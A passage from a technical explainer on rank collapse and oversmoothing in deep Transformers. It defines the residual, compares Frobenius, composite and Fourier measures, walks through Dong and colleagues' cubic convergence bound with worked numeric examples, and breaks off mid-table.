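# Rank collapse, token uniformity and oversmoothing in deep Transformers: definitions, measures and names

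## How attention makes tokens more alike

A Transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence into a list of vectors, one for each element, and then revises all the vectors together in each layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Large language models and many image systems now use versions of it. The elements of the sequence are called tokens. In a text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the network starts by looking up a learned vector for it. Researchers also use "token" for the element's vector at any layer, and this is what they mean when they write about tokens becoming alike.

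With n tokens and d numbers per vector, the vectors stack into a token matrix X with n rows and d columns. Each row is a token and each column a feature. (Conventions vary: Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, write tokens as columns, which transposes every formula.)

A Transformer takes a sequence as input, so an image must first be turned into one. The Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into square patches, lists the pixel values of each patch, and maps each list to d numbers with a learned linear projection. An image of H by W pixels gives HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives 196 tokens. The network adds a "class token" that belongs to no patch, and its final vector is used to predict the image's label.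 The model comes in three sizes, with 12, 24 and 32 layers and d equal to 768, 1024 and 1280 respectively.

Attention without a mask ignores order, so shuffling the input rows only shuffles the output rows in the same way. Both designs therefore add a position vector to each token before the first layer. Each row of the token matrix then encodes both what the element is and where it is in the same d numbers.

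### One Transformer block

Each layer, or block, contains an attention step and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Skip connections and layer normalisation surround both.

In the attention step, three learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, over √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query. Softmax then converts each row of scores into weights. It takes the exponential of every score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total for the row, which makes the row sum to one. If P is the n-by-n matrix of these weights, then

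P = softmax( X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d_k )

attention output = P X W_V

Row i of the output is a weighted average of the value vectors, P_i1 v_1 + … + P_in v_n, where v_j is the value vector of token j. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the weight on later tokens to zero; the remaining weights still sum to one. In practice, a layer computes several such averages in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight.

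The MLP consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, and it processes every row separately with the same weights. A skip connection adds a step's input to its output. Layer normalisation takes one row at a time, subtracts the mean of its d entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. Writing F for either the attention step or the MLP, and LN for layer normalisation, the two common arrangements are

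post-norm: X becomes LN( X + F(X) )

pre-norm: X becomes X + F( LN(X) )

The original Transformer was post-norm and the Vision Transformer is pre-norm. According to *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026), pre-norm has largely replaced post-norm in large models because deep models are easier to train with it.

Of these components, only attention combines one token's row with another's. An MLP can move two tokens closer together or further apart, but it computes each token's output from that token alone.

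### What repeated averaging does

Suppose two tokens are single numbers, 0 and 4, and each layer replaces each token with 0.75 of itself plus 0.25 of the other. After one layer, the first token is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the second is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3. After two layers they are 1.5 and 2.5, and after three they are 1.75 and 2.25. The difference between them halves with each layer, falling from 4 to about 0.004 after ten layers.

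If the first token's new value puts weight a on the first token, and the second token's new value puts weight b on it, the new difference is a − b times the old one. Here the difference halves because 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Softmax weights are never zero, so without a mask a − b always lies strictly between −1 and 1, and every such average brings the two numbers closer. The reduction can be small, however. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the factor is 0.98, and the difference is still 3.3 after ten layers.

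Under a causal mask, the first token can draw only on itself, so it stays at 0. The second token, with a weight of 0.25 on the first, goes from 4 to 3, then 2.25, then 1.69. The two still converge, but to the first token's value rather than the midpoint. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that tokens converge in attention-only networks (stacks of attention layers with no skip connections or MLPs) if the learned matrices stay within bounds and one token can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens over several layers.

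In the symmetric example, the mean stays at 2 throughout because the columns of weights sum to one as well as the rows. Softmax guarantees this only for the rows. In *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, Lapenna and Fioresi (2026) found that attention enforcing both conditions keeps tokens distinct for longer than softmax does, though the tokens still converge without skip connections.

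Control theorists call this kind of process a consensus algorithm, in which agents each hold a number and repeatedly average with one another until they agree. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues treat the Transformer as a step-by-step version of one. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar comparison with models of opinion dynamics, where people move towards the views of others and give most weight to views near their own. In some of those models, people ignore distant opinions altogether, and the population can settle into several camps. Softmax weights, however, can be tiny but not zero. In the idealised Transformer that the paper analyses, which has no MLPs, tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly into one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares the process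 to brushing dollops of paint together, which first makes swirls and eventually a single colour.

Real attention doesn't use fixed weights. It computes new ones from the tokens at each layer, and it also multiplies by the value matrix. Suppose each layer in the first example also doubles its result. The tokens start at 0 and 4, then become 2 and 6, 6 and 10, and 14 and 18. Their difference stays at 4 while they keep growing, so it shrinks relative to their size. Whether the tokens are becoming alike therefore depends on whether we measure their difference by itself or relative to their size.

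"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) mentions "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions" and offers multiple heads as a remedy. The remark concerns a single layer and doesn't address the effect of depth.

There is direct evidence that averaging also makes tokens more alike in a complete network, at least before training. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a 48-layer language model with random initial weights and with its skip connections, MLPs and normalisation in place. With such weights, attention is close to a plain average over each token and its predecessors, so the third token gives a weight of about one third to each of the first three. The researchers subtracted a fraction of this average from the attention matrix. The larger the fraction, the more slowly the tokens grew similar with depth, and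 subtracting the whole average eliminated most of the increase in similarity. A trained network may behave differently, since training can concentrate the weights on a few tokens.

### Rank, singular values and cosine similarity

Work on this subject constantly uses three ideas from linear algebra: rank, singular values and cosine similarity. The rank of a matrix X is the number of linearly independent rows, which is also the smallest number of vectors from which every row can be built by scaling and adding. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices at right angles to one another, and the singular values are the sizes of those matrices (formally, the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX). The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so the singular values give more detail than the rank alone. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided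 by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Consider the token matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. The singular values are 3 and 1. The 3 is the size of what the tokens share, their mean (1.5, 1.5) repeated in both rows, and the 1 is the size of what sets them apart. The cosine is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/(√5 × √5) = 0.8. Averaging with the weights 0.75 and 0.25 then has this effect:

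| Layers of averaging | First token | Second token | Singular values | Rank | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 1 | (1.75, 1.25) | (1.25, 1.75) | 3 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.946 |
| 2 | (1.625, 1.375) | (1.375, 1.625) | 3 and 0.25 | 2 | 0.986 |
| 3 | (1.5625, 1.4375) | (1.4375, 1.5625) | 3 and 0.125 | 2 | 0.997 |
| Limit | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 0 | 1 | 1.000 |

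After three layers, the cosine is within 0.5% of its maximum, but the rank stays the same after any finite number of layers.

### Do the tokens of a deep model end up the same?

If every layer averages, the tokens of a deep model should end up the same. This largely holds for attention-only networks. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that, under certain conditions, the token matrix approaches one whose rows are all identical. Yet Transformers with dozens of layers work well, so either the other components limit this process or it stops before it does serious harm. Settling the question also requires a definition of "the same". For example, the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 and form a matrix of rank one, but they are not equal.

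In the extreme case, all token vectors are exactly equal. Their value vectors are then equal too, and any weighted average of them is that same vector, whatever the attention weights. MLPs, skip connections and normalisation also keep equal vectors equal, so later layers cannot separate the tokens unless the design adds position information to their vectors again. The shared vector may still contain information about the input as a whole, but no token's vector contains information specific to its own content or position.

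A language model predicts the next token at every position, so if every position has the same vector, it must make the same prediction everywhere. Wang and colleagues show that its best prediction is then to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the text. Tokens that are nearly equal allow only a slightly better result. In three training runs of their 48-layer post-norm model, at learning rates of 0.0012, 0.0015 and 0.0018, the tokens collapsed and the loss (prediction error) then stayed near the value that frequencies alone would give. The frequencies that fitted best were those of the pooled training data rather than those of each separate sequence, which suggests that the model's predictions also no longer depended on which text it was given. The same model trained for 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006 without collapsing, so depth alone did not determine the outcome.

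For an image classifier, the damage is less direct. The Vision Transformer predicts the label from the class token alone, so it needs only one informative vector at the end. Tokens becoming equal in the last layer might therefore do no harm. The remaining layers would have no differences between tokens to use, however, if this happened in the third layer.

Collapse can also obstruct learning. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) proves that in a network at initialisation with uniform attention weights, where the tokens have collapsed, the query and key matrices lose the gradients that training uses to adjust them. When the tokens are exactly equal, every choice of attention weights gives the same average. Queries and keys affect only those weights, so changing the queries and keys doesn't change the output. The paper also considers whether the first steps of training might restore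 the rank of the later layers, since layers before the collapse keep their gradients.

### Two meanings of "residual"

The word "residual" has two unrelated meanings in these papers. Vaswani and colleagues call the skip connection a "residual connection". Following this usage, Trochelmann and colleagues call the attention step or MLP that runs alongside the skip connection a "residual branch", and shrinking that branch's output "residual scaling". Wang and colleagues report that the "residual norm", the size of the vectors just after the skip connection has added input to output, grows as a model collapses.

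Dong and colleagues use "residual" to mean what is left of the token matrix after subtracting the nearest matrix with identical rows. For them, collapse means that the norm of this residual goes to zero. One paper can therefore describe collapse by a growing residual norm and another by a vanishing one without contradicting each other. Always calling the path that bypasses a layer a "skip connection", and using "residual" only for the remainder after subtraction, avoids the confusion.

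## The residual: distance from a matrix of identical tokens

Dong and colleagues define the residual of a token matrix X as

res(X) = X − 1xᵀ, where x is the vector that minimises ‖X − 1xᵀ‖

Here 1 is a column of n ones, so 1xᵀ is the matrix with x in every row. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a matrix. The residual is zero exactly when the tokens are equal. The definition doesn't specify a norm, though the choice affects both x and the size of the residual.

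### The mean token

The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, ‖X‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With this norm, the squared distance from X to a matrix with some vector z in every row is the sum of the squared distances from each token to z. Let m be the mean token, (x_1 + … + x_n)/n. Splitting x_i − z into (x_i − m) + (m − z) and squaring gives

Σ ‖x_i − z‖² = Σ ‖x_i − m‖² + n ‖m − z‖²

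The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The first sum on the right doesn't depend on z, and the last term is zero only when z = m. The unique best x is therefore the mean token. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, reach the same result by setting a derivative to zero.

The tokens (2, 1) and (2, −1) have mean (2, 0), so their residual has rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a Frobenius norm of √2, or about 1.414.

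Wu and colleagues define their measure directly as μ(X) = ‖X − 1mᵀ‖_F, without the minimisation. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (2022) describes the same number geometrically, as the Frobenius distance from X to the set of all matrices with identical rows.

The mean token is the average of each feature over the tokens. Layer normalisation instead subtracts the mean of each token's own features, so it doesn't remove what the tokens have in common.

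The squared distances between all pairs of tokens add up to n times the squared Frobenius norm of the residual, so a small residual also means that the tokens are close to one another. In the example, the only pair is 2 apart, and 2² = 2 × (√2)².

### Other norms, and Dong's composite size

Other norms can favour other vectors. Two of them matter here. The first, ‖X‖_1, adds up the absolute values in each column and takes the largest total. The second, ‖X‖_∞, does the same for the rows. Suppose there are four tokens with a single feature each, 0, 0, 0 and 4, and we subtract the same number from all of them:

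| Number subtracted | Frobenius norm | Largest column sum | Largest row sum | √(column × row) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (the mean) | 3.46 | 6 | 3 | 4.24 |
| 2 (halfway between the extremes) | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The mean is best in the Frobenius norm, the median in the column norm and the halfway point in the row norm. The last column is the measure that Dong and colleagues use in their theorems and plots:

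‖X‖_1,∞ = √( ‖X‖_1 ‖X‖_∞ )

In this measure, 0 and 2 tie for best, and the mean is worse than either.

Dong and colleagues use the composite because their proof needs an inequality that can be repeated at every layer. If R is the residual before an attention layer, their bound on the new residual's column norm contains ‖R‖_1² ‖R‖_∞, and their bound on its row norm contains ‖R‖_1 ‖R‖_∞². Each bound depends on both norms, so neither can be applied layer after layer by itself. Multiplying the two bounds gives one that depends only on (‖R‖_1 ‖R‖_∞)³, so the composite size of the new residual is at most a constant times the cube of the old one.

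Dong and colleagues point out that the composite is not a true norm. It is positive for every nonzero matrix, and doubling a matrix doubles it, but it does not always satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. For example, let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). The composite is √2 for each, for a total of about 2.83. But A + B has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), so its largest column sum and largest row sum are both 3, and its composite is also 3. This matters when a layer adds the outputs of several heads. Dong and colleagues handle that case by applying the triangle inequality to the column and row norms separately, then combining the results.

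The choice of measure doesn't affect whether the residual goes to zero. For a matrix of fixed dimensions, both the Frobenius norm and the composite lie between the largest absolute entry and √(nd) times that entry, so if one goes to zero, so does the other. Wu and colleagues argue this more generally for any measure that is zero exactly when all tokens are identical and that changes by at most L times the Frobenius norm of any change in X. Such a measure never exceeds L times μ(X), so it goes to zero whenever μ does.

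In that sense they are right to call μ equivalent to the residual of Dong and colleagues, although they write that residual with a Frobenius norm, which the original definition doesn't specify. But the values are not interchangeable, because a residual of 0.1 in one measure may represent a larger or smaller distance from identical tokens than 0.1 in another.

### Dividing by the size of the token matrix

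The residual can shrink either because tokens are becoming alike or because they are all becoming small. If each layer halves the tokens (2, 1) and (2, −1), the residual falls from 1.414 to about 0.0014 in ten layers. The tokens still point in the same two directions, and their difference shrinks in proportion to their lengths, so the relative residual, ‖res(X)‖/‖X‖, stays at 0.447.

The relative residual also detects the opposite case, where the tokens' mean grows but the differences between them stay the same. In an earlier example, two tokens went from 0 and 4 to 14 and 18 in three layers. The Frobenius norm of their residual stayed at 2.83, but the relative residual fell from 0.71 to 0.12.

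Its value depends on the norm. For the tokens (2, 1) and (2, −1), with the mean subtracted:

| Measure of size | Residual | Token matrix | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 1.414 | 3.162 | 0.447 |
| Composite size | 1.414 | 3.464 | 0.408 |
| Largest singular value | 1.414 | 2.828 | 0.500 |

For the composite, the largest column sum of the residual is 2 and its largest row sum is 1, which gives √2. The corresponding sums for X are 4 and 3, which give √12. Subtracting the mean minimises the composite here, but not for the tokens 0, 0, 0 and 4, where it gives a composite ratio of 4.24/4 = 1.06. A properly minimised residual can't be larger than the original matrix, because subtracting the zero vector is always an option. To reproduce a composite ratio, readers therefore need to know which vector the researchers subtracted.

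Researchers who study graph neural networks have examined the problem of scale most closely. These networks process items joined by links, such as people in a social network, and each layer mixes an item's vector with those of its neighbours. The researchers usually measure oversmoothing with "energies", which sum either squared differences between neighbours or squared distances from the pattern that repeated mixing tends towards. When the mixing weights for each item sum to one, as in attention, that pattern is a matrix of identical rows, and the second kind of energy is the squared Frobenius norm of the residual.

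In *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025) argue that such an energy is hard to interpret unless it is exactly zero. If it falls by a factor of 100, the vectors may be converging, only shrinking, or doing neither to any important degree. They say that most studies reporting a decay used very deep networks with little or no training, and that the decay came only from the small initial weights. They also prove that, in a simplified graph network with no nonlinear functions and under mild conditions on random weights, the remainder vanishes relative to the favoured pattern however large the weights are. An undivided energy may not reveal this if the vectors grow at the same time.

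*Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (2025) describes a related mismatch between the measure and the network. Some graph networks pull the node vectors towards a pattern in which well-connected nodes have larger values, so the vectors don't become equal. An energy that measures how far the vectors are from being equal can then reach zero only if they all shrink to zero, which the paper calls "over-shrinking".

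The same ambiguity affects theorems about Transformers that bound the undivided residual. If every value matrix halves its input, the residual goes to zero, but so does the whole matrix X. Layer normalisation removes the ambiguity when it fixes the length of every row. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, each token has length 1 after normalisation, so ‖X‖_F is √n and μ(X) is √n times the relative residual.

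Dong and colleagues plot the relative residual, measured in the composite size. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) uses the same ratio for attention-only networks with random initial weights, in a small Vision Transformer configuration applied to the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. The ratio is 0.489 with one layer, 0.077 with two, 0.0008 with three and 0.0000018 with four, and it stays at about that last value up to twelve layers. The plateau is probably rounding error, since standard 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits.

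Dividing the residual by the input's size does not correct for changes in token size between layers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues plot the residual at each layer of an image model, divided by a quantity measured at the input, to show the effect of removing skip connections and MLPs. Because that denominator is the same for every layer, the curve also falls if all tokens shrink. Elsewhere in the paper, they avoid this problem by dividing by the size of the token matrix at the same layer.

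A weakness of the relative residual is that it falls whenever the shared part grows. Adding 18 to the first feature of both example tokens gives (20, 1) and (20, −1), which are as far apart as before, but the relative residual drops from 0.447 to 0.05. A later layer could undo this by subtracting the same vector from every token. Reporting the residual and the size of X separately would show which of the two had changed.

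### The Fourier definition

Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe oversmoothing in terms of signal processing. They treat each column of the token matrix as a signal across the tokens and use the discrete Fourier transform to write it as a sum of n waves. The first wave has frequency zero, so it is constant, and is called the direct-current (DC) component. They call the rest the high-frequency component, and they define a low-pass filter as an operation that, when repeated, drives the ratio of the high-frequency component to the DC component to zero.

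Both parts are already familiar. A constant wave has the same value at every token, and that value is the average of the column. All the other waves sum to zero over the tokens, so they contribute nothing to the average. In matrix form,

low part = (1/n) 11ᵀ X = 1mᵀ

high part = (I − (1/n) 11ᵀ) X = X − 1mᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The low part is the mean token repeated n times, and the high part is the Frobenius residual. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, write out the same identity and conclude that the high part vanishes only when all tokens are equal. No Fourier transform is needed to compute either part.

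"High-frequency" is therefore a misleading name, since it covers slow variation as well as fast. Four tokens with the values 3, 3, 1, 1 change once, and four with the values 3, 1, 3, 1 change at every step, but both signals have a mean of 2, a high-frequency part of norm 2 and a relative residual of 0.447. Shuffling the tokens never changes these three numbers. For an image, treating the patches as a line or a grid also makes no difference, because the constant part is the same.

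Some papers measure particular frequencies. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2025) defines the "high-pass filtered" token matrix as X minus its mean token, which is the residual, but its plots show only the strength of the highest frequency, which alternates from each position to the next. That strength can fall while the size of the residual stays the same, if slow variation replaces fast variation.

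The Fourier ratio and the relative residual use the same two parts but divide by different things. Let r be the Frobenius norm of the high part over that of the low part. In each column, the low part is constant and the high part sums to zero, so the two are at right angles and Pythagoras' theorem applies:

‖X‖_F² = ‖low part‖_F² + ‖high part‖_F² = (1 + r²) ‖low part‖_F²

The high part has norm r‖low part‖_F. Dividing this by ‖X‖_F gives

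relative residual = r / √(1 + r²)

In the running example, both rows of the low part are (2, 0), so its norm is √8. This gives r = √2/√8 = 0.5, and 0.5/√1.25 = 0.447, as before.

Wang, Han and colleagues, whose 48-layer language model appeared in the previous section, use a third version. Their "token similarity" is the squared norm of the low part divided by the squared norm of X. It equals 1 − (relative residual)², or 1/(1 + r²), and it rises to one as the tokens become identical. The three versions convert as follows:

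| High-to-low ratio r | Relative residual | Token similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.9999 |

For small values, r and the relative residual are almost the same. Token similarity makes the matrix look much closer to collapse because it depends on the square of the residual. At a similarity of 0.99, the differences between tokens are still about a tenth of the size of the matrix.

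These conversions hold only for the Frobenius norm. Dovonon and colleagues write the Fourier ratio for whole matrices with a subscript 2, which normally denotes the largest singular value. With that norm, the high-to-low ratio and the relative residual in the running example are both 0.5, whereas the formula would convert a ratio of 0.5 into a relative residual of 0.447.

The ratio r also has no value when the mean token is zero. Wang, Zheng and colleagues require a low-pass filter to drive the ratio to zero for every starting signal, and they state that every softmax attention matrix does so. But suppose the tokens are 1 and −1, and each step replaces each token with 0.75 of itself plus 0.25 of the other. They become 0.5 and −0.5, then 0.25 and −0.25, and their mean is always zero, so r is never defined. The residual halves at each step, while the relative residual stays at one. The statement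 therefore needs an exception for such signals, though a randomly chosen signal would almost never be one.

Dong and colleagues' residual already measures the distance from a matrix of identical rows. Wang, Zheng and colleagues present their Fourier account as an advance on this because it specifies which rank-one matrix the tokens approach, but it adds only a fixed norm, and with it an explicit formula for the vector to subtract.

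### What a small residual shows

A small relative residual means that the tokens are nearly identical on average. In the Frobenius norm, it is the root-mean-square distance of the tokens from their mean, divided by their root-mean-square length. A value of 0.01 means that the tokens typically differ from their mean by about 1% of their typical length.

Even when the relative residual is small, a single token can differ greatly from the rest. If 99 tokens are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), the relative residual is only 0.14, although the last token is at a right angle to all the others. In a Vision Transformer, the exception could be the class token, on which the prediction depends.

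The differences between tokens may still be usable when the residual is small. Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose FeatScale, which multiplies the low- and high-frequency parts by separate learned weights. In the image models they trained, the weights on the high-frequency part were consistently larger, and the gap widened with depth. A network can therefore learn to enlarge a small residual, unless rounding has already erased it.

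A matrix with a small residual can still have full exact rank. The tokens (2, 0.001) and (2, −0.001) have a relative residual of 0.0005, but their matrix has rank 2. However, since 1mᵀ has rank one, every singular value of X after the first is at most the Frobenius norm of the residual. In this example, the two singular values are 2.83 and 0.0014. Software that calculates rank treats singular values below a threshold as zero, and Dovonon and colleagues note that the result is highly sensitive to this threshold. The example has rank 1 with a threshold of 0.01 and rank 2 with a threshold of 0.0001.

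## Why attention alone drives the residual to zero

The earlier examples of repeated averaging used fixed weights, so the difference between two tokens shrank by the same factor in every layer. Attention computes new weights from the tokens in each layer. Dong and colleagues proved that this can make the differences in an attention-only network shrink faster with every layer. As tokens become alike, their attention weights become alike too, so each average removes a larger share of the differences that remain.

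### One layer of attention

Consider a layer with one head and no mask. Write the token matrix as X = 1xᵀ + R, where x is the mean token and R is the residual, and let W_QK stand for W_Q W_Kᵀ. Before the division by √d_k, the scores are

X W_QK Xᵀ = (1xᵀ + R) W_QK (x1ᵀ + Rᵀ)

Multiplying out gives four terms:

| Term | Its entry in row i, column j depends on | Effect on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
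| 1xᵀ W_QK x1ᵀ | neither i nor j | none |
| R W_QK x1ᵀ | i only | none |
| 1xᵀ W_QK Rᵀ | j only | the same in every row |
| R W_QK Rᵀ | both i and j | different from row to row |

Scores that are constant along a row have no effect because softmax divides by the row's total. Adding c to every score in a row multiplies each exponential by e^c, and it multiplies the total by e^c as well, so the weights stay the same. The attention matrix is therefore

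P = softmax( 1uᵀ + E ), with E = R W_QK Rᵀ / √d_k

where uᵀ = xᵀ W_QK Rᵀ / √d_k is the part of the scores that all rows share. Many models also add bias vectors to the queries and keys, but these can only change u.

If E were zero, every row of P would be the same list of weights, qᵀ = softmax(uᵀ). Every token would receive the same weighted average, so all tokens would be identical after a single layer. The weights in q need not be uniform; almost all the weight could be on one token, as long as every row is the same.

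E contains R twice, so halving R makes E four times smaller. When R is small, the rows of P therefore differ from qᵀ only by an amount of order R². Since each row of P sums to one, P1 = 1, and the weighted averages are

PX = 1xᵀ + PR = 1(xᵀ + qᵀR) + (P − 1qᵀ)R

The matrix 1(xᵀ + qᵀR) has identical rows, so it adds nothing to the new residual. Only (P − 1qᵀ)R can contribute. If R has small size r, the factor P − 1qᵀ is of order r², so the product is of order r³. Multiplying by the value matrix W_V changes the size by at most a constant factor, so the new residual is also of order r³.

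### An example with two tokens

Take the tokens (2, s) and (2, −s), which are the previous section's example when s = 1. Let the score be the plain dot product of two tokens, and let the value matrix be the identity. Each token then has a score of 4 + s² with itself and 4 − s² with the other. The 4 comes from the shared part and has no effect on the weights.

The weight a token puts on itself exceeds the weight it puts on the other by tanh(s²), the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to s² when s is small and close to one when s is large. After the layer, the tokens are (2, s tanh(s²)) and (2, −s tanh(s²)). Since tanh(s²) is never larger than s², the new value of s is at most s³. Repeating this bound and the exact calculation gives:

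| Layers | Bound from 0.5 | Exact value from 0.5 | Bound from 2 | Exact value from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 8 | 1.9987 |
| 2 | 0.00195 | 0.00184 | 512 | 1.9973 |
| 3 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 134,217,728 | 1.9959 |

The bound falls from 2⁻¹ to 2⁻²⁷ in three layers, whereas an average that halved the difference at each layer would need 26 layers. The exponent triples with each layer, so the residual falls doubly exponentially with depth.

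When s starts at 2, the bound grows and gives no useful information. The tokens still converge, but slowly, because each puts 99.97% of its attention weight on itself. It takes more than 100 layers for s to fall from 2 to 1, and then five more layers bring it below 10⁻⁹.

### The theorem for many layers

For a network with one head per layer, Dong and colleagues prove the following. Let X_0 be the input and X_L the token matrix after L layers, and let β be a number such that ‖W_QK‖_1 ‖W_V‖_1,∞ ≤ β in every layer. As before, ‖·‖_1 is the largest column sum of absolute values and ‖·‖_1,∞ is the composite size. Then

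‖res(X_L)‖_1,∞ ≤ (4β/√d_k)^((3^L − 1)/2) × ‖res(X_0)‖_1,∞^(3^L)

The exponents come from applying the bound for one layer repeatedly. If r is the size of the initial residual and a = 4β/√d_k, the residual is at most a r³ after one layer, a(a r³)³ = a⁴ r⁹ after two, and a¹³ r²⁷ after three. After L layers, the exponent of r is 3^L and the exponent of a is 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−1) = (3^L − 1)/2.

The bound shrinks only if a r³ < r, which means r < 1/√a. Regrouping the powers shows that this condition on the input is enough for all later layers:

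r_L ≤ (√a r_0)^(3^L) / √a

The bound goes to zero if √a r_0 is below one and to infinity if it is above one. Dong and colleagues state the condition as 4β < √d_k, or a < 1, for inputs with a small residual. How small the residual must be depends on a. With a = 0.25, a residual of 3 is too large, since the bound rises to 6.75. With a = 4, a residual of 0.1 is small enough, since the bound falls to 0.004.

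Real inputs can easily fail this condition, because the composite size adds up entries over tokens and features. In a residual with 128 rows and 768 columns, entries of 0.1 give a composite size of about 31, while a = 1 requires less than 1. The two-token example has a = 4 and a composite size of √2 s, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for s below 0.354, but the tokens converge from any starting value. Dong and colleagues call their estimate "rather pessimistic" and report that collapse occurs far more widely in experiments.

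Classical theorems about products of averaging matrices give only an exponential rate, meaning that the residual shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard attribute the faster rate to the fact that attention matrices depend on their input and on one another, whereas the classical results assume independent matrices. They also derive a cubic bound for attention matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one. For a single head, the new residual is at most λβ/√(n d_k) times the cube of the old one, where λ is at most one and both the residual and β use the largest singular value as the norm. The derivation approximates the weights to first order, so it applies only when the scores are small.

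### Two gaps in the published proof

To show that P is close to 1qᵀ, Dong and colleagues replace eˣ with 1 + 2x. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki point out that this step requires any two entries in the same row of E to differ by at most 1.256, a condition missing from the original, because eˣ exceeds 1 + 2x beyond that point. The condition holds once the residual is small enough, since E shrinks with the square of the residual.

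Both papers also bound the largest column sum of a product AB by the largest row sum of A times the largest column sum of B. This bound is false in general. If A is a column of 100 ones and B is the number 1, the bound is 1, but AB has a column sum of 100.

The cubic rate doesn't depend on either step, and a short calculation recovers it in the Frobenius norm. For token i, raise the scores gradually from uᵀ to uᵀ + E_i, where E_i is row i of E. At each stage, the token's weighted average of the rows of R changes at the rate R_i W_QK C / √d_k, where R_i is row i of R and C is the covariance matrix of the rows of R under the current weights. The largest singular value of C is at most the squared length of the longest row of R, and so at most ‖R‖_F². Combining all the tokens gives

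‖new residual‖_F ≤ ( ‖W_QK‖_2 ‖W_V‖_2 / √d_k ) × ‖R‖_F³

where ‖·‖_2 is the largest singular value. This holds for scores of any size, though it still implies convergence only from a small enough residual.

### Several heads and the path decomposition

With H heads per layer, the model multiplies each head's output by that head's part of an output matrix and adds the results. Let W_h be the value matrix of head h times its part of the output matrix, and let β satisfy ‖W_QK,h‖_1 ‖W_h‖_1,∞ ≤ β for every head and layer. The theorem of Dong and colleagues then holds with a replaced by 4βH/√d_k. For the same β, the largest admissible residual is √12, or about 3.5, times smaller with 12 heads than with one.

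The same paper introduces a way of writing out the whole network, the path decomposition. A layer with two heads computes P_1 X W_1 + P_2 X W_2. Feeding this sum into a second such layer gives four terms, one for each choice of a head in the first layer and a head in the second. In general,

output = sum over all paths of P_path X W_path, plus a vector shared by all tokens

A path consists of one head from each layer. P_path is the product of those heads' attention matrices, and W_path is the product of their matrices W_h. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 12¹² paths, or about 8.9 trillion.

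A product of matrices whose rows sum to one also has rows that sum to one. P_path therefore takes weighted averages of the original tokens however long the path is, and W_path applies the same linear map to each average. If every P_path has nearly identical rows, so does every term, and so does the sum of the terms. Adding layers increases the number of terms exponentially, but according to Dong and colleagues this can't offset the doubly exponential decay of each term's residual.

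The paths depend on one another, because the attention matrices in the second layer are computed from the combined output of all heads in the first. The single-head theorem therefore doesn't apply to one path in isolation. The proof for several heads doesn't use paths. It bounds the combined residual of all H heads in one layer and applies that bound across L layers. The path decomposition is more useful with skip connections, which add shorter paths that bypass some layers.

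### Attention-only networks in experiments

The previous section gave the relative residuals that Masumura and Taki measured in untrained attention-only networks (ViT-Tiny, with 192 features and 3 heads). The same values allow a rough test of the cubic rate:

| Depth | Relative residual | Cube of the value above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | |
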